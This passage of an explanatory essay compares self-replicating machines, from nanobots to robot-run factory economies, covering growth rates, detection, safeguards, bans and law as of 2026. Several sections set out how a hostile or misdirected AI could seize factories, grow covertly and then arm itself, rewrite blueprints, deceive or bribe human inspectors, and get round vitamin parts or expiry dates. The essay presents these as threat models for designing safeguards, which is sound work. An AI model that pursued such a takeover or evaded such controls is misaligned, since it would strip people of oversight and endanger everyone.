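where R is Earth's radius, ε is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the sunlight that the surface absorbs. At 4 °C of warming, P is about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas estimates that nanobots held to this rate would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that climate monitoring would detect them at about this level of warming. If they let the temperature rise by 19 °C, they would need about seven months. They would reach the heat limit when their mass was only 0.001%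 of that of living things, with some 17 doublings still to go.

The 20-month estimate looks too long. Freitas estimates 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished nanobot but multiplies that by the mass of all living matter, less than a quarter of which could become nanobots. Multiplying by the mass of the finished nanobots instead gives about 10<sup>23</sup> joules, the same amount he says burning the whole biosphere would release. At 10<sup>16</sup> watts, that takes about four months.

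Finney (2000) disputed the 100-megajoule figure in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted to a mailing list. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and anyone designing nanobots to escape notice would try to keep their heat low. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Nanobots could also avoid detection by temperature measurements if they copied themselves slowly enough, though Freitas estimates that they would then need many years to consume the biosphere. Plants would grow back in the meantime, so the nanobots would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year just to outpace regrowth. He thinks people would still find them by sampling soil, water and air. Finney considered it absurd that nanobots could consume the biosphere in secret, because people would notice the loss of a city long before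 they noticed the warming.

His more serious objection is that detecting nanobots does not stop them, as one of Freitas's own cases illustrates. Freitas describes airborne nanobots that build themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases, run on sunlight and could eventually block out the sun. They copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If people first noticed them when they covered 1% of the sky, they would cover all of it three and a half hours later. Freitas proposes removing them with fine nets carried by other nanobots, but each sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. He adds that growth would stop being exponential once the sky was dark, letting the defenders catch up, and that sensitive dust monitors might give a much earlier warning. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on people having built the nets and monitors beforehand.

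### Land, energy and heat

Large robots would mostly harm living things by taking their space. They would gain little from consuming plants, because they need metals and silicon from rock, and energy from sunlight or fuel. *Applications*, another section of NASA's 1980 study, retells a thought experiment by the physicist Freeman Dyson about a small solar-powered robot that builds copies of itself from desert rock. The descendants of a single robot could generate ten times as much power as the United States. The robots in this story stay under control, and after a bitter debate Congress lets them multiply across the western states, provided that each one keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned.

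Land could run out surprisingly soon. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder works out what it would take to cover all the world's land with thin solar film, which would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 18. That is a difference of

log<sub>2</sub>(6,000 / 18) ≈ 8.4 doublings

so an economy that started at today's energy use and doubled every year would fill the land in less than nine years. A year before the end, half of the land would still be free. Shortages of minerals would not reliably prevent this. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Copper would become a limit only when solar film covered most of the land.

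Nuclear power would need much less land, but it would add heat. By Freitas's formula, about nine doublings of today's energy use would warm the planet by 4 °C, not counting the greenhouse gases that would amplify the warming. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

Forethought estimates that if humanoid robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 10<sup>14</sup> of them, or more than 10,000 for every person. The estimate leaves out the energy that factories and mines would need, so the real maximum would be lower. People would be in danger well before the robots reached that number, because people need land and sunlight to grow food.

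### Pricing people out

Robots could take what people need without attacking anyone. Joy quotes a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined North and South America, slightly more efficient mammals from the north displaced almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

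This could begin while every robot was still obeying its owner. In Binder's account of the first years of a robot economy, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise. Prices later fall because robots can make almost anything cheaply. The exceptions would be things robots cannot produce more of, above all land and the sunlight that falls on it. Moravec's argument is strongest for land and sunlight, and weak for goods such as clothes or cars.

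Moravec thought governments could limit this harm by taxing the robot industries, and that they might support people "in high style" this way, perhaps for a long time. Binder is less sure that they would choose to. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this is part of what makes them accountable. If robots did both jobs, every state could resemble a country whose rulers live on oil money and can ignore their people. So the change that creates the danger could also weaken the political limit on it.

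### Four sizes compared

The table compares nanobots with three kinds of larger replicator. Only the factories in the third row have a doubling time based on existing industry, and even that assumes full automation. Nobody has made a careful estimate for centimetre-sized robots, so the table gives a range, from the roughly six weeks in which rat populations can double to the three to six months that Lackner and Wendt expected for their desert auxons. The time for nanofactories is based on Freitas and Merkle's summary of Drexler's design, which would make its own mass of products in about an hour.

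| | Doubling time | Materials | Visibility | Mobility | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nanobots** | Minutes with ample food; months near the heat limit | Living matter, or air and sunlight | Invisible one by one; heat or haze in large numbers | Drift on wind and water | Waste heat, scarce elements, very hard to design |
| **Centimetre robots** | Perhaps weeks to months | Soil and ore, or parts from other machines | Easy to see but easy to hide | Crawl, or ride on vehicles | Furnaces, power supply, imported chips |
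| **Humanoids with factories** | About a year | Ore, fuel, chips and many industrial materials | Mines, plants and power lines visible from orbit | Robots go where people go; factories stay put | Chip plants, electricity, transport |
| **Large robots made by nanofactories** | Hours for a small nanofactory; days to weeks for a whole economy | Purified carbon-rich chemicals | Nanofactory fits on a desk; large numbers give off much heat | Robots and small nanofactories both portable | Chemical supply, power, cooling |

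Centimetre-sized robots are a middle case. People could not chase millions of them through drains and cellars, but could find the furnaces and fields of solar panels that a colony would need to make its parts from soil. Robots that took motors and chips from cars and household appliances would not need the furnaces. Like the predatory space probes that live on other probes, they would depend on machines they had not built, so they would have to stay near people.

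Large robots made by nanofactories look like the most dangerous case, if nanofactories can work. A single one-kilogram nanofactory that copied itself every hour would become about a million in 20 hours. Together they could then produce the mass of about 17,000 humanoids, each weighing 60 kilograms, every hour. But at 1.1 kilowatts per kilogram, they would also give off more than a gigawatt of heat, as much as a large power station produces. Somebody would have to supply that energy, along with a thousand tons of purified chemicals every hour, so only the early doublings could take place unnoticed in a garage.

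### How long people would have to respond

A group of N machines with enough resources to reach L machines can double log<sub>2</sub>(L / N) more times. Growing from 1,000 machines to a billion takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years at one doubling a year but 20 days at one a day. A group found at 1% of its limit can double fewer than seven more times, because log<sub>2</sub>(100) is about 6.6. If it started with 1,000 machines and its limit were a billion, two thirds of its growth time would already have passed.

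Stopping the growth takes work as well as time. To hold a population steady, people have to disable machines as fast as new ones appear, which is

N × ln 2 / T

machines per unit of time, where T is the doubling time. The last column of the table applies this to 10 million machines, or 1% of a billion.

| Doubling time | From 1,000 to a billion | From 1% to the limit | Machines to disable each day |
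|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 6.6 years | 19,000 |
| 1 month | 20 months | 6.6 months | 230,000 |
| 1 day | 20 days | 6.6 days | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 seconds | 5.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 600 million |

An army might be able to destroy 19,000 machines a day, but closing the plants that make them would be easier. Ten million humanoids doubling once a year would need another 10 million in the first year. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou is planned to make 10,000 a year, so the group would need 1,000 plants of that size. Closing them would stop the growth without anyone having to fight the robots. This wouldn't work against nanobots, because each one carries the machinery to make more.

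Shortages would lengthen these times, which would help the defenders, and better methods would shorten them.

### Would large machines be easier to stop?

There is a good case that people would stop a runaway group of large robots. People can see a mine or a power station from orbit, and a factory takes months to build. A replicating industry also has to keep thousands of sites supplied, any of which could fail. Freitas adds that defenders have a general advantage, because destroying a complicated machine takes far less effort than building one; a small bomb can wreck a large factory.

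The advantage of visibility is smaller than it seems, however, because people would have welcomed most of these factories. A new steel mill is not a sign of an outbreak if the country has been building steel mills all year. People would have to detect a change in who controls the mills or what they are for, which satellite photographs can't show.

The 20 years in the table could also be misleading. A nanobot outbreak might well start from one machine, but a hijacker or an AI with other aims could take over robots and factories that people had already built. A group that already had a tenth of the resources it could ever use would reach its limit after 3.3 more doublings, in a little over three years. It would also be doing useful work when it was taken over, and cutting off its electricity might mean cutting off a city's too. Joy quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber,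 who predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy abhorred Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in this reasoning.

Large robots could also fight back. Freitas describes a two-stage attack in which nanobots first multiply quietly, then stop copying and only destroy. He thinks that after the switch, the defenders' only remaining advantage is whatever they prepared in advance. A hostile AI that controlled a robot economy could use the same plan. In Binder's central case, such an economy can produce new equipment each year worth nearly 80% of the equipment it already has. If it stopped growing, it could make weapons instead and use them to guard its mines and power lines. An AI running a thousand factories could also plan for years and choose when to switch, while a nanobot is too small to plan much.

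A runaway group might also change its methods. Suppose that people find a group at 1% of its limit, doubling once a year, and spend two years negotiating over what to do. If the AI in charge then develops nanofactories that cut the doubling time to a week, the remaining 4.6 doublings take about a month. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether nanofactories can work. But Forethought expects robot economies to move towards smaller and faster machines in any case, so a slow group could speed up even without them.

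The reassuring view therefore seems right about a young group that still needs outside suppliers. It is much less convincing about a group that already runs most of an economy, and people might not notice when a group passes from the first stage to the second.

### Weapons from factories that cannot copy themselves

Some writers think replication is the wrong thing to worry about. The Foresight Institute essay compares two nanofactories, the more capable of which cannot copy itself, and concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. Drexler and Phoenix reached a similar conclusion. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for their paper, Phoenix called runaway replication a distant issue. He was more worried that a convenient factory could make "powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity"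 and so start an arms race or a war. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, expected the first nanotechnology weapons to be large, such as jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by huge numbers of nuclear weapons. The world would have to survive those before microscopic machines could threaten the biosphere. He also doubted that hostile nanobots would stay in place while defenders swept them up in nets, since nanobots that defenders can detect might detect the defenders too.

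Replication matters more over longer periods. Suppose that each year a plant can either make 10,000 armed drones or build another plant like itself. Over two years, copying makes no difference, because two plants making drones for one year produce the same 20,000 as one plant making them for two. Over ten years, a plant that never copies itself produces 100,000 drones. If it and its copies spend nine years building plants and one year making drones, they produce more than 5 million. For someone worried about the next two years, what a factory can make therefore matters much more than whether it can copy itself.

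Replication also determines how well a group recovers from an attack. If an attack destroys 99% of an ordinary arsenal, the remaining weapons cannot replace the losses. A replicating group that loses 99% of its machines can return to full size in fewer than seven doublings, provided that the remaining 1% includes every kind of machine it needs. This condition is harder for large robots to meet than for nanobots, which can regrow from a thousandth of their population, because a thousandth of an industrial economy may not include a chip plant. The Foresight essay is right that a machine's ability to replicate has little bearing on what it could do if someone seized it tomorrow. But the essay goes too far in calling this information worthless, because people need it to decide how urgently to act and whether a partial victory is enough.

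Governments have the clearest reason to want replicating factories. In 1980, *Applications* listed military robots among the likely uses of replicating machines on Earth. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that a small country with enough robots could have more firepower than a much larger one without them. Forethought thinks the leading nation could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. A rival two years behind and growing at the same rate would stay at a quarter of the leader's output, so its government would be tempted to loosen the limits on its own factories, or to attack while the leader still had few.

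## Which safeguards would keep a replicating group within its limits?

A replicating group would be most likely to stay within its limits if it depended on something that outsiders controlled and that it could neither make nor seize. Designers can also build limits into the machines. These limits work well against copying errors, but a hijacker or an AI that runs the factories could leave them out of the next machines it orders. Most proposed safeguards come from the debate about nanobots, and some suit large robots much better than others. No law in force at the end of 2026 requires any of these safeguards.

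### Instructions from a central transmitter

In a broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends them out one step at a time. The building machines recognise only a small set of simple commands and stop when the commands stop. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Large replicators could work this way too. In 1980, NASA's engineers considered having workers on Earth run a lunar factory and supply the information it needed to copy itself.

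When all the machines use a single master copy of the plans, errors cannot build up from one generation to the next. If the machines lose their link to the transmitter, they stop replicating instead of following old orders. But this safeguard depends on who controls the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle see an advantage in letting operators quickly switch all the machines to building something new. A hijacker who took over the transmitter could do the same, and so could a misdirected AI that was already running it.

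Broadcasting suits nanobots because they have little room for memory, but a large robot that received the whole broadcast could record it and replay it to others. Designers could try to prevent this by leaving out the memory, but a robot needs a good deal of memory to find and mend a broken pipe.

### Parts and fuel that the group cannot make

Designers can also make every copy depend on a vitamin part that only an outside supplier provides. Withholding the part prevents new copies. An artificial fuel gives the supplier more control, because withholding it also stops existing machines.

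*To evolve or not to evolve* describes two such cut-offs for replicators on the Moon. One is common salt, which Earth would have to ship because the Moon has so little sodium and chlorine. Without it, the machines could not make motor magnets, clear glass or silicone, or renew the chemicals they use to extract metals. The other is a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which miners would dig from asteroid debris near the lunar south pole. Both cut-offs depend on location. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and on Earth a group could take salt from the sea.

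A vitamin part, which the robots must get from an outside supplier, works as a safeguard whatever causes them to exceed their limits, because a mutated machine and a disobedient AI both need it. It fails once the group can make the part, seize the supplier or stockpile enough of it. For a nanobot, chemists could choose a molecule not found in nature. An equivalent is harder to find for large robots, because they run on electricity, which any solar panel can supply, and a robot-run economy with its own chip plants no longer needs outside chips.

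The owners would also have a commercial reason to let the robots make every part themselves. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central supply depots become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows. So a vitamin part, which the robots need but can't make, would probably protect people best in the early years, while people still ran the chip plants. To keep that protection, people would have to keep the plants out of the robots' control and accept slower growth.

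### Blueprints that an error scrambles

Changing one bit in an ordinary blueprint might make a gear slightly wider and leave everything else alone. Designers could encrypt the blueprint so that each part depends on all the rest. A single wrong bit would then turn the whole blueprint into nonsense when the machine decoded it. The machine could not build the copy, so the group could not evolve through changes to its blueprint.

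Ellery and Eiben would rather repair errors. In the simplest method, a machine stores three copies of its description and goes with the majority for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a small independent chance u of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of about

3u<sup>2</sup>

If u is 10<sup>−9</sup>, this is 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. With a description of 10<sup>9</sup> bits, an error would get through about once in every 300 million times the description is copied. Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five copies and adding several layers of more efficient error-correcting codes.

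Both methods work at any size, and large machines have more room for the spare copies. But they protect only the blueprint, so a badly made robot arm can still build other bad arms. An AI that holds the key can also write a different blueprint and encrypt it correctly.

Ellery and Eiben would limit what the robots themselves can do by fixing the connections in each robot's neural network in advance, so that it cannot learn on the job. They would also let the robots receive messages but not send them to one another. They admit that fixing the connections is difficult because 3D-printed circuits vary slightly and need some adjustment after manufacture. A bigger drawback is that robots that cannot learn would struggle to do all the varied work of an industrial economy, and the estimates of yearly doubling assume that robots do all of it.

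### Counters and expiry dates

Ellery uses a physical tail of memory cells as a generation counter, because a count kept only in software is easier to corrupt. The machine removes a cell before it copies anything. The weak point is the second counter, which limits each machine to two offspring per round and could fail. A design with one offspring per round doesn't need that counter, but it takes 20 or 21 rounds instead of 13 to reach about 1.6 million machines. The slower design looks like the better choice, since its only disadvantage is the extra time.

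Ellery proposes, as a last resort, storing a computer virus that disables the control network of any machine that begins a third offspring. The virus would give the network settings that leave it able only to output those same settings. Ellery also considered having the virus set all the network's connections to zero, but metal whiskers can grow across broken circuits and might reconnect them.

An expiry date has to be the same calendar date for every machine in the group. If each machine instead works for five years after its completion, its offspring start with a fresh five years and the group can go on for ever. A shared date five years away limits a factory that doubles once a year to five doublings, or 32-fold growth. To limit nanobots that double every 1,000 seconds to the same growth, the date would have to be 83 minutes away.

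Expiry dates are therefore more practical for factories than for nanobots, but also harder to enforce. Few governments would let their country's steel mills shut down on schedule, so someone would need the authority to postpone the date, and a hijacker could try to steal that authority. Robots that can build a factory can probably also build one without an expiry date.

### Factories that stay where they are

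In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanotechnology does not need free-moving replicators. Early proposals, including Drexler's own, relied on tiny self-copying machines to increase production quickly. A nanofactory with all its tools fixed in place could be just as productive, and it could not move around, live off natural resources or evolve by small steps. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

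Building small tools into a large machine would also reduce the number of units in which copying could go wrong. Software developer Kragen Sitaker (2016) points out in *Approaches to limiting self-replication* that the smallest unit able to copy itself could then be a metre wide, whereas a living cell is about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. For the same total mass, there would be about a quadrillion times fewer units.

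Keeping factories fixed in place would do little to limit a group of large robots unless people also limited what its mobile robots could fetch. Phoenix and Drexler make a convincing case that nobody needs to build free-moving nanobots to get the benefits of nanotechnology. But a fixed factory can still make another factory if something delivers the materials and carries the new one away. If its products include capable robots, they can do both jobs. Ordinary factories raise the same problem, since mining robots and driverless trucks can bring ore to a furnace.

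### A step that only a person can perform

Sitaker also suggests leaving one step to a person. Someone might shovel in the raw material, carry finished parts from one machine to the next, or install a fuse that activates the completed robot. The group can then grow only as fast as people do that step. If an inspector needs a month to approve a new factory, 100 inspectors can approve 1,200 factories a year, even if the robots could build a million. Nobody could approve nanobots one at a time, so this safeguard is much better suited to large machines.

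However, robots that can build a factory can also do a manual step reserved for a person, such as using a shovel or fitting a fuse. The step therefore has to require something only the person has, such as a secret code. Even then, an AI might deceive or bribe the inspectors. The owners may also want to remove the step, because it limits growth just as a shortage of human operators would.

In another of Sitaker's schemes, two kinds of machine can each build the other kind but not their own. If people supply the plans and materials for only one kind at a time, production does not grow exponentially. This might work in a small workshop, but in an industrial economy all the factories normally run at once, so the condition is not met.

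The table sets these safeguards against the causes of departure.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop | Large robots compared with nanobots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast architecture | Build-up of copying errors; growth after a lost link | A hijacker or misdirected AI at the transmitter | Weaker, because robots have room to record the plans |
| Vitamin part or artificial fuel | Any departure, while outsiders control the supply | Any departure, once the group makes, seizes or stockpiles it | Weaker once robots run the chip plants |
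| Encrypted or error-corrected blueprint | Copying errors in the description | Badly made tools; anyone who holds the key | About equal |
| Generation counter or expiry date | Growth past the cap, even with no link | A broken counter; builders who leave it out | Easier to set but harder to enforce |
| Fixed factories | Foraging by the factory or its tools | Growth supplied by mobile robots | Much weaker |
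| Human step | Unattended growth, including growth under badly written rules | Deceived or bribed inspectors; robots that can do the step | Stronger |

### The Foresight Guidelines

Many of these ideas appear in the Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for nanotechnology. Drexler, Merkle and others began drafting it at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the Foresight Institute put a version online for comment in 2000. Freitas and Merkle reproduce its central rule: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Under the code, developers should also keep audit trails that let investigators trace every replicating system, and should share the means of production only with people who accept the code. Anyone could have the finished products unless they posed a risk to global security.

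The drafters modelled the nanotechnology code on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering. Jacobstein reports that privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting experiments for review under those rules. The nanotechnology code has a much weaker record. Zyvex, the first company to endorse it, employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write it. Jacobstein concedes that talk of long-term risks and regulation made it hard to win acceptance. He later rewrote the code as scorecards on which organisations rate themselves from 0 to 5. Since nobody has built a nanofactory, it is unclear whether a company would follow the code if doing so cost money.

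The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the code might be "a bit too cautious". He was most interested in encryption against hijackers, and asked whether living cells had evolved anything similar to protect their genes from viruses.

The central rule is difficult to apply to large robots. A nanofactory that takes in purified chemicals easily meets it. NASA's lunar factory and the desert auxons would break it, because their purpose is to build copies from natural soil. A robot-run economy would also take its ore from nature, but through mines and plants that most people would call a controlled environment. Depending on the interpretation, the rule either forbids robots to mine or hardly restricts them.

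Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" only if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. Good error correction could bring a large replicating industry close to meeting the condition on mutation. But on Earth, the industry would need land and sunlight, so it would compete with living things and fail the test.

### Relinquishment, bans and defences

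Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, a proposal he called relinquishment. The campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, according to Hughes (2007) in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*.

Freitas and Merkle object that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups that might have developed defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who connects a British act of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets to the German missiles that later hit London. This example is weak because the two events were almost 70 years apart and many other causes contributed to the second.

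Jacobstein makes the stronger argument that even a ban that is 99.99% effective would leave the remaining 0.01% able to develop the technology. With a replicator, a single violation may be enough to defeat the ban. He notes that the treaty against biological weapons was violated on a massive scale from the start. Controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked, but the raw materials for those weapons are hard to get, whereas nanofactories would use carbon, which is available everywhere.

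By this reasoning, large replicators are more like nuclear weapons than like nanobots. They need mines, power stations and chip plants, which inspectors can find, so governments could check a limit on large replicators more easily than a ban on nanobots. But they would find such a limit much harder to agree on, because it would mean giving up economic growth.

Kurzweil proposed a narrower policy he called fine-grained relinquishment, under which researchers would give up machines able to replicate in a natural environment but continue the rest of nanotechnology. In 2000 Freitas asked for an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made from nonbiological hardware, with an exception for computer simulations. Phoenix and Drexler later agreed that the law should prohibit dangerous self-replicating nanomachines.

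A narrow ban has some precedent. Freitas and Merkle cite an account in which US authorities banned the use of genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories in the 1980s. This delayed the use of oil-eating bacteria on spills by a few years, until scientists improved the bacteria without genetic engineering. They also compare nanotechnology to pyrotechnics, where anyone may buy a highway flare but only a few countries may own nuclear explosives.

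Freitas's moratorium has no size limit, so it would apply to auxons. It might also apply to a harmless laboratory robot that found scattered modules and built a copy of itself without help, which the Columbia group is now working towards. It would probably not apply to a network of robot-run factories that bought their materials from one another.

The same writers also disagree about defences. Freitas would use defenders that cannot copy themselves, built and put in place before any attack. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, he calculates that they can hold a population of nanobots steady if their total mass is at least

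M<sub>d</sub> = (t<sub>d</sub> / τ) × M<sub>r</sub>

where M<sub>r</sub> is the mass of the nanobots, τ is their copying time and t<sub>d</sub> is the time a defender needs to find and disable one. If t<sub>d</sub> is 10 seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, the defenders need only 1% of the nanobots' mass. They would also need early warning. Freitas estimates that 10<sup>21</sup> microscopic monitors could check every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. All the monitors together would fill only 1,000 cubic metres, but they would use about 10 gigawatts of power.

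Joy called a defence of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Kurzweil agreed with Freitas about the early stages but expected that defenders would eventually have to copy themselves on the spot. Jacobstein does not rule out defenders that replicate under outside control, but he warns that attackers could turn a defence system against whatever it protects, much as the body attacks itself in an autoimmune disease.

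Joy's worry seems most justified for defenders that replicate freely, because they would break the central rule of the Foresight Guidelines and give a hijacker control of a worldwide network. Such defenders are much less necessary against large robots. By Freitas's formula, a defender that takes a day to disable a robot can keep a group of 365 from growing if each robot needs a year to copy itself. People can also close the plants that make the robots. A government whose rival had replicating arms factories might still decide that it needed some of its own.

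### The law at the end of 2026

No machinery, robot or AI law in force at the end of 2026 limits machines that build copies of themselves, and none of the main ones mentions them. The US Congress came closest to the subject in 2003. In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines and for their release into natural environments. Section 5(c) of the Act as signed orders a study of such machines but sets no limits on them. Freitas and Merkle wrongly write that the final law kept only a study of molecular self-assembly.

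Standards bodies have concentrated on more immediate matters than self-replication. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* lists four working groups in the international standards committee on nanotechnology, which cover terminology, measurement, health and the environment, and materials. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, aims to prevent injuries to people who work near them.

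The European Union's machinery rules apply to large robots, but they deal with one machine or production line at a time. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the current directive in January 2027. Under the new rules, a machine whose software learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. This would forbid a factory robot from leaving the factory to dig for ore. But if a company defined the robots' task as building factories, the robots could keep building more without breaking this rule.

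The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, but this refers to software. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model that evades their control. Either law could help prevent an AI from taking over a group of robots, but neither limits how many factories an obedient AI may build.

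International law is no more specific. Jacobstein warns that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. A private replicating factory on the Moon would come under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. Each government decides what that supervision involves.

EU law contains something like Sitaker's human step. Anyone who makes a machine, even for their own use, must have a named person sign a declaration that it meets the safety rules. A company in the EU therefore cannot legally let its robots build and start up new robots unless a person takes responsibility for them. That may restrain a company that wants to stay in business, but a hijacker or a misdirected AI could start the robots without the signature.
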